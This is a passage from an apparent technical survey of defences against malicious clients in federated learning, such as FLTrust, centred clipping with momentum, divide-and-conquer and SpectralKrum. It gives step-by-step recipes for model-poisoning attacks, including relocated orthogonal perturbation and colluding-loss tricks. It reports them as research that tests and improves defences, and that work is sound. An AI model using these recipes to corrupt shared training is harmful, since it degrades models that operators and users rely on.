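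With scores this low, an adaptive attacker might also be able to outscore honest clients. A score of 0.4 means a typical honest update was about 66° from the reference. An attacker who could estimate g₀ and send an update 45° from it would score 0.71, and the server would give that update almost twice the weight of a typical honest one. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test adaptive attackers, ran each test only once and drew the root examples from the same distribution as the test images.

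### Testing what each client's model does

A server with its own data can also run each client's model on that data and check its outputs, without computing a reference update. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fabricated Flips* to stop an attack they had designed, in which malicious clients have no real data and train on synthetic images. Their defence, REFD, checks whether a model favours one class or has unusually low confidence in its answers. They report accuracy close to that of training without an attack. However, they built REFD around the typical signs of their own attack, so this result does not show how well REFD would handle other attacks.

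Kritharakis and colleagues (2025) use a more general measure, loss, which measures a model's error. The server computes each model's loss on trusted data, uses a standard clustering method to split the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The method requires only an honest server and one honest client. A trusted client with its own data could take the server's role.

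They explain why this could work with a simplified version that keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Suppose that the loss on the server's data never differs from the true loss by more than δ. At least one client is honest, so the winning model's loss on the server's data is no higher than that of the best honest model, and therefore no higher than the honest average. Converting both sides to true losses adds at most δ each time, which gives

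f(new model) ≤ average of f over the honest clients' models + 2δ,

where f is the true loss. A malicious client can win only with a model that performs about as well as the honest ones.

This argument concerns a simplified version of the method that, like Krum, outputs a single client's model and so again depends on one client. It does not directly apply to the full method, which averages several models. The inequality also offers little protection against backdoors, since a backdoored model can have a low loss on clean data.

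In tests with ten clients, five began attacking at round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10, the loss-based method's accuracy was 64.9% to 65.5% under three simple attacks, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Multi-Krum did equally well there, but under label flipping on MNIST its accuracy fell to 49.8%, while the loss-based method reached 98.4%.

The conditions were favourable because the clients' data were IID and the attackers acted independently. The server also had far more data than in the FLTrust tests. Kritharakis and colleagues gave it the part of the standard test set that they did not use to measure accuracy, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

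Colluding attackers could probably exploit the clustering step, which starts from the lowest and highest losses. Suppose the honest models have losses of about 0.5, four attackers submit models with a loss of 2.5, and a fifth submits a model with a loss of 100. The clustering groups the four models with the honest ones because 2.5 is much closer to 0.5 than to 100. The server then averages them all, even though the losses on the trusted data show that the four models are bad.

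### Judging a model from one example per class

A server with only a few examples cannot measure accuracy well. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each example by using embeddings, the vectors that an image classifier's inner layers compute from an image before the classifier gives its answer. In a good classifier, images from different classes have clearly different embeddings.

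FedGraM's server holds one example per class. It computes the examples' embeddings with each client's model and puts the cosine similarities of all pairs into a table, known as a Gram matrix. It then computes the matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With ten classes, the norm is 10 if all the embeddings are identical and about 3.2 if they are all perpendicular. A high norm therefore suggests that the model confuses the classes. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

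Wu and colleagues simulated 500 clients, with a tenth taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, FedGraM's accuracy stayed between 72% and 74% under three attacks, whether 5%, 10% or 15% of the clients were malicious. With 15% malicious, the trimmed mean reached 49% under Baruch and colleagues' small shifts and 51% under Min-Max. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached during training. The server also discarded at least twice as many models as there were malicious clients on average, which left a comfortable margin for error.

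FedGraM still failed against one of the attacks, Min-Sum, on all three datasets when the server lacked examples of some classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because FedGraM cannot check how a model treats the missing classes. They advise operators to collect examples of every class where possible.

They also designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients train their models to spread all embeddings as far apart as possible, even those of the same class, and ignore correct classification. Such a model scores very well on FedGraM's measure but is useless as a classifier. On CIFAR-10 with fairly evenly distributed data, the attack cut accuracy to 22% when the server took a plain average of the remaining models, but accuracy was 72% when it used a trimmed mean.

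The combination works because the attackers' models have unusual weights, which FedGraM does not measure and the trimmed mean limits. A server that uses both no longer relies only on its own examples. The gain was smaller with more uneven data, where adding the trimmed mean raised accuracy from 41% to 66%. Attackers who designed their models to get past both checks might do better, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

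### Using server data to choose between rules

Hybrid-R, the defence in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), uses the server's data to choose among the results of existing aggregation rules. In each round, it applies several rules to the same updates, makes a trial model from each result, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on 100 reference examples.

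Hybrid-R still depends on the server's data, but less than FLTrust does. A bad reference dataset can make Hybrid-R choose the wrong rule, but the output is still one that an established rule would have produced, whereas in FLTrust a bad reference directly changes every client's weight. However, Hybrid-R cannot do better than the best rule on its list, and choosing among the rules helps little if an attack defeats all of them in the same round.

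Yue and colleagues compared Hybrid-R with Balance, a defence that uses the server's data more directly. In their version of Balance, the server computes a reference update and accepts only client updates within a certain distance of it. This distance shrinks as training goes on. Both defences used the same 100 examples, and the 30 clients held non-IID data. Balance lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy under a backdoor attack when between 20% and 50% of clients were malicious. Hybrid-R's average accuracy loss across different attacks stayed well below 10 points with 30% to 50% malicious clients.

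Hybrid-R also remained robust when two groups of attackers used different methods at once, or when the attackers changed methods between rounds. It takes more computation than Krum, at 1.33 seconds compared with 0.30 on CIFAR-10, although a server could run the rules in parallel.

Reference data did not always help. Under the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R could do worse than a variant that combined several rules without server data. Balance could do worse than centred clipping, which also uses no server data. Yue and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the server uses the same 100 examples in every round. If it always picks the result that looks best on them, it may gradually favour models that suit those examples rather than the clients' data as a whole.

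They then designed TrapSetter, an attack on their own defence. The attackers use their own data to estimate the next honest model, search close to it for weights that give poor accuracy, and send updates that steer the server's model towards those weights. With 30% to 50% malicious clients, TrapSetter reduced accuracy under Hybrid-R by 5 to 15 percentage points more than other leading attacks did. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 40% malicious clients, larger reference datasets generally reduced the damage under both Hybrid-R and Balance.

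## From 2020: the previous round's result as the reference

A server with no data of its own still has the result of the previous round. If that result was sound and training changes slowly, honest updates should not lie far from it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021; first released in 2020) builds a defence on this idea. The clients compute momentum, and the server combines their updates by centred clipping.

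### Momentum

Without momentum, an honest client sends the gradient from its latest batch of examples. With momentum, it keeps a running average and sends that instead:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ + β·mᵢ.

Here gᵢ is client i's new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the new gradient counts for a tenth and the influence of older ones fades by a tenth each round, so the client sends roughly the average of its last ten gradients. If the true gradient hardly changes and the errors in different rounds are independent, the variance shrinks to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its former value. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls to 23% for β = 0.9 and to 7% for β = 0.99.

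This makes a malicious update harder to hide. In the earlier image-classifier example, honest updates were about 18.2 apart, and a shift of 0.005 on every weight did not stand out. With β = 0.9, honest updates are only about 4.2 apart, while the same shift puts the malicious update about 7.1 from a typical honest one.

The clients have to do the averaging. Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary momentum, which the server applies after aggregation. With server-side momentum, the aggregation rule still compares noisy gradients, so attackers can deviate as much as before.

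Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that some use of history is necessary. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the medians use only the current round's updates. For any such rule, there is a simple training problem on which the expected error stays at least of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures the curvature of the error function. The proof relies on small shifts that add up, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack. It needs at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds, or 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it does not cover the usual experiments with five attackers. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, also stress that the result does not mean such rules fail on every problem.

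### How centred clipping works

The server chooses a radius τ and takes the previous round's result as the centre, v. It then does the following:

1. It measures the distance from v to each client's update.
2. It leaves an update within τ of v unchanged, and pulls any other update straight back towards v until it is exactly τ away.
3. It averages all the updates, and this average is both the round's result and the next round's centre.

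In symbols,

new v = v + (1/n)·Σᵢ (mᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

Each client can move the result by at most τ/n. With 25 clients and τ = 1, five attackers together can move it by at most 0.2, whatever they send. The server discards no updates, and its computing time grows with n, while Krum's grows with n².

The server can also repeat the clipping within a round, each time using the latest average as the centre. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) explains that, with enough repetitions, the result is the geometric median if τ is very small and the plain average if τ is very large.

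Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with at most 10% of clients malicious, enough repetitions from any starting point give

E‖v − x̄‖² ≤ 4000·δ·ρ²,

where x̄ is the mean of the honest updates and ρ² is a limit on the expected squared distance between any two of them. One clipping step is enough if the starting point is already about as close to x̄ as honest updates are to one another. The usual single step therefore depends on a good centre.

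The bound is loose. With one attacker among 25 clients, it allows an error of about 12.6ρ, while the best any rule could guarantee is 0.2ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce the constant. The radius in the proof also depends on the spread of the honest updates, which the server would have to know, as Malinovsky and colleagues note.

A further theorem shows that if the clients use momentum and the server's rule meets a bound of this kind, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, shrinks roughly in proportion to √((1/n + δ)/T). The average therefore goes to zero as T grows, even with attackers present. Ignoring constants, 50 clients of whom five are malicious need about six times as many rounds as 50 honest ones. The theorem assumes IID data and the same malicious clients throughout.

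### Results on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five were malicious in most tests, and 11 were in the test of the reversed-average attack from *Fall of Empires*. Centred clipping did best in almost every test. It performed nearly as well as training without attackers against both the reversed-average attack and the small shifts used by Baruch and colleagues.

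*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tests with five attackers. Under the small-shift attack, centred clipping reached 36.9% accuracy without momentum and 84.6% with momentum at β = 0.99. The trimmed mean's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 82.9%, so most of the improvement came from momentum rather than clipping.

Centred clipping had a clearer advantage when there were no attackers but some classes were rare. On a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy because they learned just the two most common digits. Clipping keeps a contribution from every client, and the imbalance did not affect it.

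### A centre the clients can calculate

A client that has the last two models can calculate the centre from them, much as Alipour and Amiri's attacker recovered the other clients' contributions:

v = (old model − new model) / learning rate.

If a weight goes from 0.500 to 0.497 and the learning rate is 0.1, the centre's value for that weight is 0.03. A hospital that takes part in every round can calculate the whole centre this way, but a phone that takes part only once would need other attackers to give it the previous model.

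Suppose the clipping radius τ is 1, the centre is (0, 0) and the honest mean is (3, 0). An attacker who adds a disturbance to the honest mean, as earlier attacks did, might send (3, 3). This is 4.24 from the centre, so the server pulls it back to about (0.71, 0.71), which still has a component of 0.71 in the honest direction. An attacker who adds the disturbance to the centre can send (0, 1). The server leaves this update unchanged because it is only 1 from the centre, though it has no component in the honest direction and so doesn't help training.

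Suppose 20 honest clients all send (3, 0), which the server clips to (1, 0), and five attackers send the same malicious update. If they send (3, 3), the result is (0.94, 0.14), about 9° off the honest direction. If they send (0, 1), it is (0.80, 0.20), about 14° off.

The attack works even if its update is clipped. Clipping would shorten an update of (3, 100) to (0.03, 1.00), which does almost the same harm. Özfatura and colleagues found that disturbances of length 1, 10 and 100 around the centre worked equally well against centred clipping. A short disturbance is harder for other defences to detect.

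Clipping depends on distance and ignores angle, so the server accepts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) without clipping them, although only (1, 0) helps. Özfatura and colleagues chose disturbances at right angles to the centre because a reversed update is easier to detect by its direction. In one test with β = 0.9, malicious updates had an average cosine similarity to the centre of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for honest updates, so a server that also checked angles would have flagged the honest clients first.

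The harm also accumulates over rounds. Under the small-shift attack, one round's disturbance had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the next even without momentum, and 0.995 with β = 0.9. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the disturbance's sign every other round, a model trained with the trimmed mean learned normally. Momentum reduces the noise that hides an attack, but it also keeps the reference steady, which makes the reference easier to push in the same direction every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) bases another attack on this observation, keeping the signs of the malicious changes fixed from round to round.

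A poisoned result then becomes the next centre. In the example, the server clips around (0.80, 0.20) in the next round, and the attackers place their new disturbance there. If the honest mean stays at (3, 0), the centre approaches it but settles about 0.25 away, where the updates from 20 honest clients balance those from five attackers. If random errors put honest updates about 3 from the centre, the server cuts each one's distance from the centre to a third, and the centre settles farther from the honest mean, about 0.75 away.

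### The relocated orthogonal perturbation attack

Özfatura and colleagues turned these observations into an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP):

1. The attackers calculate the previous round's result from the broadcast models.
2. They choose a target that is nine tenths this result and one tenth the current honest mean.
3. They take a vector of ones and remove the part that points along the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to it.
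4. They scale this vector to length 1, add it to the previous result and send the sum.

The attackers can also use the previous round's result alone as the target, so they don't need to see any honest updates. On IID CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, this version cut accuracy to 40.1%, compared with 46.2% for the standard attack. On non-IID data it was weaker, cutting accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 28.9% for the standard attack.

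The table gives accuracy in per cent under centred clipping with τ = 1 and β = 0.99, when five of 25 clients are malicious. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Small shift | Reversed average | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-IID | 98.7 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 90.7 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 87.3 | 90.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
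| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 60.8 | 83.8 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 59.0 | 61.0 | 19.2 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 33% in "best-case scenarios", but some individual losses are larger. On IID CIFAR-10, accuracy was 37 percentage points lower under ROP than under the reversed-average attack, and on CIFAR-100 it was 42 points lower. On MNIST, ROP hardly reduced accuracy.

Özfatura and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10, here with β = 0.9:

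| Malicious clients among 25 | IID, ROP | IID, small shift | Non-IID, ROP | Non-IID, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 63.0 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 43.8 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 80.1 | 23.6 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 33.4 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 26.7 |
| 12 | 31.4 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 13.8 |

ROP's advantage is greatest when there are few attackers. With two attackers and non-IID data, it lowered accuracy by about 22 points more than the small-shift attack did. Once about a third of the clients were malicious, the two attacks were about equally harmful. Momentum still helped against ROP. On IID data, a single attacker reduced accuracy to 60.4% without momentum, compared with 85.4% with β = 0.9.

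The tests also cast doubt on the claim that the choice of radius hardly matters. Karimireddy and colleagues had found similar accuracy for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but they tested without momentum. On non-IID MNIST with β = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, Özfatura and colleagues' model failed to reach normal accuracy even without attackers. They suggest that the server learned too little from each round because of the small radius and the slow response of momentum together.

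A malicious update close to the centre can be far from the honest ones. In the example, (0, 1) is 3.2 from the honest mean, so a rule that compares clients' updates with one another can detect it. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for Multi-Krum in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*. Its accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 was 89.2% without an attack and 88.2% under ROP, while centred clipping fell from 87.4% to 47.4% in the same tests.

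### Sequential clipping

To make the reference harder to predict, Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping, which changes the centre several times within a round. With groups of three, the server does the following:

1. It sorts the clients by the cosine similarity of their updates to the previous result and divides the sorted list into three clusters.
2. It forms groups by drawing one random client from each cluster.
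3. It averages the first group's updates and clips the average to within τ of the previous result.
4. It uses the clipped average as the centre for the next group, and continues until the last group's clipped average becomes the round's result.

ROP attackers send nearly identical updates, which tend to land in the same cluster and then go to different groups. The attackers can calculate the centre for the first group, but later centres depend on honest updates and on the random draw. Bucketing also averages small groups, but it ignores similarity when forming them.

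In the earlier example, a group with one attacker at (0, 1) and two honest clients at (3, 0) averages (2, 0.33), which the server clips to (0.99, 0.16). If the next two groups are honest, they move the centre to (1.98, 0.08) and then to (2.98, 0.00), so almost none of the attack's effect remains. The order of the groups matters, because if the attacker's group comes last, when the centre has reached (3, 0), the result is (2.05, 0.32).

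As the algorithm is written, if the last group's average lies within τ of the current centre, that average alone determines the result. The three clients in that group then determine the whole step, though attackers can't choose to be among them. With 25 clients, at least one of the nine groups has fewer than three members.

Özfatura and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, sequential clipping came close to the accuracy without an attack for both IID and non-IID data. They describe it as completely robust against ROP. Clipping twice restored normal accuracy under ROP for every value of β, but results under the other attacks returned to about the level of ordinary centred clipping.

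The method assumes that attackers' updates look alike to the server. The small-shift attack can break this assumption because its updates stay near the current honest mean, so their similarity to the previous result varies with the honest updates. Attackers may then fall into different clusters, and several can end up in one group. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend momentum to reduce it. They tested five attacks, but none was designed to defeat sequential clipping. An attacker who knew the method could vary its clients' updates to spread them across clusters.

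### Attacks and successors since 2022

In their 2024 paper, Özfatura and colleagues showed that the small-shift attack could also defeat centred clipping if the shift was larger than usual. With τ = 1, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation left accuracy at 82%. A shift of a full standard deviation put the malicious updates 1.2 from the centre on average, so the server often clipped them. Clipping shortened their offset from the centre but didn't change its direction, and accuracy still fell to 50%.

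Özfatura and colleagues also introduced a hybrid attack, which shifts most weights slightly and a few by 1.5 standard deviations. The attackers choose those few with a neural network pruning method that identifies the most important weights. The attackers do not need to know the server's aggregation rule. One version reduced accuracy under centred clipping to 33.9% on IID CIFAR-10 and 17.6% on non-IID data. Accuracy under Multi-Krum, which had resisted ROP, fell to 16.3% and 9.8%. The attack was tested on ordinary centred clipping but not on Özfatura and colleagues' sequential version.

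Momentum has its own weakness if the malicious clients change during training. A client that sends corrupted gradients for a while and then behaves honestly still carries the corruption in its running average. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with three clients over 3,000 rounds. When the attack moved from client to client, the final error stayed high for every value of β tested and grew with the strength of the attack. The error did not follow this pattern when one client was malicious throughout.

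Phones that rarely take part pose a related problem, because their running averages go out of date. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) proposes reusing momentum from earlier rounds. In tests with 20 honest clients, a competing method that clips changes in momentum had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, which the paper attributes to bias from the clipping. Avoiding that bias required a careful choice of the clipping limit.

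Recent work still uses momentum. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) averages twice and proves that this can roughly halve the remaining variance. Malinovsky and colleagues combine clients' momentum with Muon, a recent method for training neural networks, and use an approximate geometric median rather than centred clipping in their main tests. Other work keeps clipping but changes the centre. In networks without a server, each participant can clip around its own model.

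*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) randomises the aggregation rule rather than the reference, with the server drawing a rule from a secret list each round. The paper proves that training converges to a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero if the listed rules are robust enough. Like Hybrid-R, this defence depends on how robust those rules are. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the best of the eight rules in the 2024 tests reached only 22.9% under the hybrid attack, so a server drawing from those eight would probably have done no better.

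## From 2021: one dominant direction or one client as the centre

A server can also take its reference from the current round's updates. The reference may be a direction in which the updates differ, as in divide-and-conquer, or one client's update, used as a centre.

### How divide-and-conquer finds a direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed divide-and-conquer after their own attacks had broken the earlier rules. In each pass, the server does the following:

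1. It picks a random sample of the model's weights, 10,000 in their tests, and looks only at those entries of each update.
2. It subtracts the average update from every update.
3. It finds the direction v along which the results vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.
4. It gives each client the score sᵢ = ⟨uᵢ − ū, v⟩², where uᵢ is the sampled part of the client's update and ū is the average.
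5. It removes the clients with the highest scores, usually f of them.

The server can repeat this with new samples. It then averages the complete updates of the clients that survived every pass.

Suppose ten clients train a model with two weights. Four honest clients send (0.2, 1), four send (−0.2, 1), and two attackers send (0, −1). The updates vary most along the second weight, where the average is 0.6. The squared distance from that average is 0.16 for each honest client and 2.56 for each attacker, so the server removes the attackers and outputs (0, 1).

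The method is good at catching small shifts that add up over many weights. In the earlier image-classifier example, honest updates were typically off by 0.01 on each weight, and Krum tended to select an update shifted by 0.005 on every weight. Over 10,000 sampled weights, that shift has length 0.5. Honest errors are independent, so they mostly cancel along any fixed direction. An honest update is typically off by about 0.01 along the direction of the attack, so the malicious update is 50 times as far out in that direction.

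Shejwalkar and Houmansadr support this with a standard lemma from robust statistics. Let ε be the malicious share of the updates and σ a limit on how widely honest or malicious updates spread along any direction. The scores separate most malicious updates from most honest ones if the average malicious update is at least √(6/ε)·σ from the average honest one. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, this distance is about 5.5σ, or a shift of 0.00055 per weight in the example. However, the lemma describes whole distributions, while a real server has to estimate the direction from a few dozen updates.

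### What one direction misses

The same attack succeeds if the honest clients in the two-weight example differ more. Suppose four honest clients send (2, 1), four send (−2, 1), and the attackers still send (0, −1). The updates vary most along the first weight, where each honest client scores 4 and each attacker scores 0. The server therefore removes two honest clients and averages the other eight updates, which gives 0.5 for the second weight. A plain average of all ten would have given 0.6, and the honest average is 1. The filter makes the attack more damaging because the dominant direction separates two groups of honest clients.

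Repeating the pass would not help here, since the honest clients differ just as much every time. Repetition protects against an unlucky sample. If an attack targets 300 of the classifier's 1,663,370 weights, one sample of 10,000 weights has about a 16% chance of including none of them, but five such samples have only about a 0.01% chance. Repetition also makes the filter harder to predict, because an attacker who knows the algorithm still can't know which weights the server will sample.

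If an attacker makes a large change to a single weight, the server would need about 115 passes to have an even chance of sampling that weight once. Every pass also removes f clients, whether or not it has found an attack. With 50 clients and f = 10, if each pass removed clients at random, about a third of the clients would remain after five passes and almost certainly none after 115.

*H+* (2025) applies a similar test, comparing each client with a reference on several segments of the update and keeping the clients that consistently resemble it. The reference comes from clean data if the server has some, and otherwise from the output of another robust rule. Checking more segments makes it harder for a client to pass by luck, but it cannot correct a reference that is wrong throughout.

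### Results for divide-and-conquer

Divide-and-conquer did far better than the earlier rules on IID data with 20% of clients malicious. An image classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 67.6% accuracy without an attack. The worst attack on divide-and-conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed specifically against it, lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. Attacks tailored to the earlier rules lowered accuracy by 36.8 points even for the best of those rules. The server knew the exact number of attackers. It also used only a single pass, so these results do not show how much repetition adds.

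FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,400 people, was much harder. Each client holds one person's handwriting, so honest updates differ a lot. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with divide-and-conquer as the defence, from 86.6% without an attack.

| Attack | Attacker sees honest updates | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to another rule | 48.1 | 12.7 |
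| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
| Attack built for divide-and-conquer | 78.6 | 10.2 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates do not all point in a single direction, so the filter cannot reliably detect malicious ones. An attacker who sees the honest updates can exploit this almost completely. When the attacker could not see them, the worst attack left accuracy at 73.9%, compared with 66.4% under Krum, the best of the earlier rules in that test.

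They also tried resampling, an early version of bucketing, to reduce the differences between honest updates. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, resampling increased the worst loss from 12.7 to 79.1 points. Mixing updates before filtering spreads malicious content over more of the filter's inputs, and here that harm outweighed the benefit of making the honest inputs more similar.

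Other attacks exploit the way spectral filters save computing time. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) considers filters that have strong guarantees and examine each update one chunk at a time. The attackers shift every chunk by slightly less than the amount that would make the filter remove anything. The total shift grows with the square root of the number of chunks, so over 167 chunks of 10,000 weights each, it is about 13 times the shift in one chunk. The paper proves that the resulting error is close to the largest that the filters' guarantees allow. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) points out that, against a filter of this general kind, an attacker who sees the honest updates can run the server's projection in advance and adjust its own update until it passes.

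### SpectralKrum: directions from past rounds

If attackers can influence the current round's dominant direction, the server might use directions from earlier rounds instead. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with Krum. The server keeps its last 50 results, discards unusually long or short ones, and finds the main directions in which the rest vary. These directions form a subspace, and the server splits each new update into a part inside it and a remainder outside. It runs Krum's selection on the inside parts and keeps n − f − 2 clients. It then rejects any client whose remainder is longer than nearly all the remainders of past results, and averages the updates that are left.

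Using a subspace as the reference instead of one direction leaves some of the same weaknesses. Attackers can gradually skew the results of successive rounds until the subspace includes the direction they want. They can also estimate the subspace from the models the server broadcasts and place most of a malicious update inside it. If no selected update passes the final check, the server uses only the one with the shortest remainder, so the round again depends on one client.

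Tripathi and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and two of the ten were malicious in the results below. They compare SpectralKrum with eight other rules in seven scenarios, six with an attack and one without. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds, for SpectralKrum and four of the other rules.

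| Attack | SpectralKrum | Krum | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 26.8 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Update placed inside the subspace | 49.7 | 26.4 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |
| Gradual push on past results | 47.5 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Reversed gradient | 49.7 | 26.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| Shift within honest variation | 48.7 | 26.4 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
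| Flipped labels | 39.0 | 27.3 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Backdoor | 47.2 | 27.8 | 50.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |

SpectralKrum is much more accurate than Krum in every row, although some of that gain must come from averaging several updates. It does best relative to the two medians and means when attackers place their updates inside the subspace, but Multi-Krum is slightly better even there. SpectralKrum does not have the highest accuracy in any row, and it takes 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

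Tripathi and colleagues conclude that their method gives no consistent advantage when malicious updates look like honest ones in the subspace. For example, clients with flipped labels still train normally, and their updates can lie mostly along directions that honest training also uses. This leaves the server no unusual remainder to detect, and a backdoor poses the same problem.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. SpectralKrum was more accurate under five of the six attacks than with no attack, which suggests that chance or its treatment of honest updates affected the results more than some of the attacks did. The stated settings are also hard to reconcile. After discarding a tenth of the past results at each end, the server has 40 left, but the method requires 50 directions, more than 40 results can provide. According to the description, the server should then fall back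 on the coordinate-wise median. SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the software must have done something else, perhaps using fewer directions.

One response is to add a second measurement. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *DP2Guard*, which clusters clients using both a spectral score and each client's median cosine similarity to the others. They argue that an adaptive attacker can too easily satisfy a single measurement. With two, the attacker has to look normal on both at once, though both still depend on the same round's updates.

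### A client as the reference

Some defences judge every update by its relation to one client, which the server either selects in each round or has appointed as trusted.

Adaptive federated averaging comes close to the selecting kind, because it sets its cut-off relative to the median client's similarity to the weighted average. If more than half the clients are honest, this median is only guaranteed to lie between two honest values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) argues that it must belong to an honest client, but if three honest clients have similarities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 and two attackers both have 0.7, the median is 0.7, which belongs to an attacker. In a test with ten of 50 clients per round, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack cut this defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 41.4 points, from 66.2%.

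If the operator appoints a trusted client in advance, the defence doesn't have to find one from the updates. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) mention a 2025 algorithm by Li, Liu and colleagues that uses trusted clients' outputs, cosine similarity and an outlier test to identify malicious participants. This approach suits a group of hospitals better than a population of phones, because hospitals can be inspected by the operator and take part in every round.

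If a server uses FLTrust's scoring rule with a trusted client's update as the reference instead of its own, an attacker who takes over that client can send the reverse of the honest average. Honest updates within 90° of that average then score zero, while a second malicious client that copies the reversed update gets a full score. If all the honest updates lie within that range, the server outputs the second client's update, however many honest clients there are. The attacker also controls the output's length, because FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the reference.

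A trusted client with unusual data can do similar damage without any attack, just as a heavily skewed root dataset ruined FLTrust's model on CIFAR-10. For example, a specialist hospital could be trustworthy and still be a poor reference for a general hospital.

A defence can also rely on a trusted period of training. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no attackers are present in the first few rounds. In these "safe rounds", the server compares the clients' gradients for the model's last layer, divides the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as honest. It records the average and spread of the similarities in that cluster. In later rounds, it accepts only clients whose similarity scores fall within a set distance of the recorded average.

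In one test on network-traffic data, a quarter of the clients began relabelling one class of examples after five safe rounds. The model still recognised 76.8% of that class under GShield, but at most 0.3% under the four other defences. GShield depends on the early rounds being safe, and Sameera and colleagues ensured this by adding the attackers only afterwards. An attacker present from the start could help to define what counts as normal.

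Taking a median over all clients avoids choosing one client as the reference, but the median can still be unrepresentative. Shrestha and Joshi compare each update's direction with the coordinate-wise median, and also check its length and its effect on accuracy on 1,000 images held by the server. They tested this on MNIST with a fifth of the clients flipping labels. With moderately uneven data, the server accepted 90.3% of honest updates and 4.2% of malicious ones. With very uneven data, it accepted 76.9% and 11.5%. Reducing the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them gave slightly higher accuracy in the second case, 96.4% compared with 95.3%.

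### CRAFT: a centre that may be malicious

CRAFT allows that the client at the centre may be an attacker. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, look for attacks using the information that updates lose when compressed. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, and different updates lose different information.

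The server decompresses each update, puts it on a common scale and compresses it again itself, so that clients cannot submit false measurements. It then records five numbers, which form the update's footprint. They measure the relative error, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the share of weights near zero, and how much smaller the file became. From these footprints, the server chooses a centre and assigns weights:

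1. For each client, it finds the smallest ball around that client's footprint that contains more than half of all clients.
2. It chooses the client with the smallest such ball as the centre. Let r* be the ball's radius.
3. It gives a client at distance D from the centre the weight a = 1/(1 + (2D/r*)⁴).
4. It takes a weighted median of the original updates, separately for each model weight.

Shome and Eiers acknowledge that a malicious client can become the centre. They argue that this is acceptable because the ball must contain a strict majority of clients, so attackers cannot form it alone. The centre would then be a typical point among honest footprints, even if an attacker sent it.

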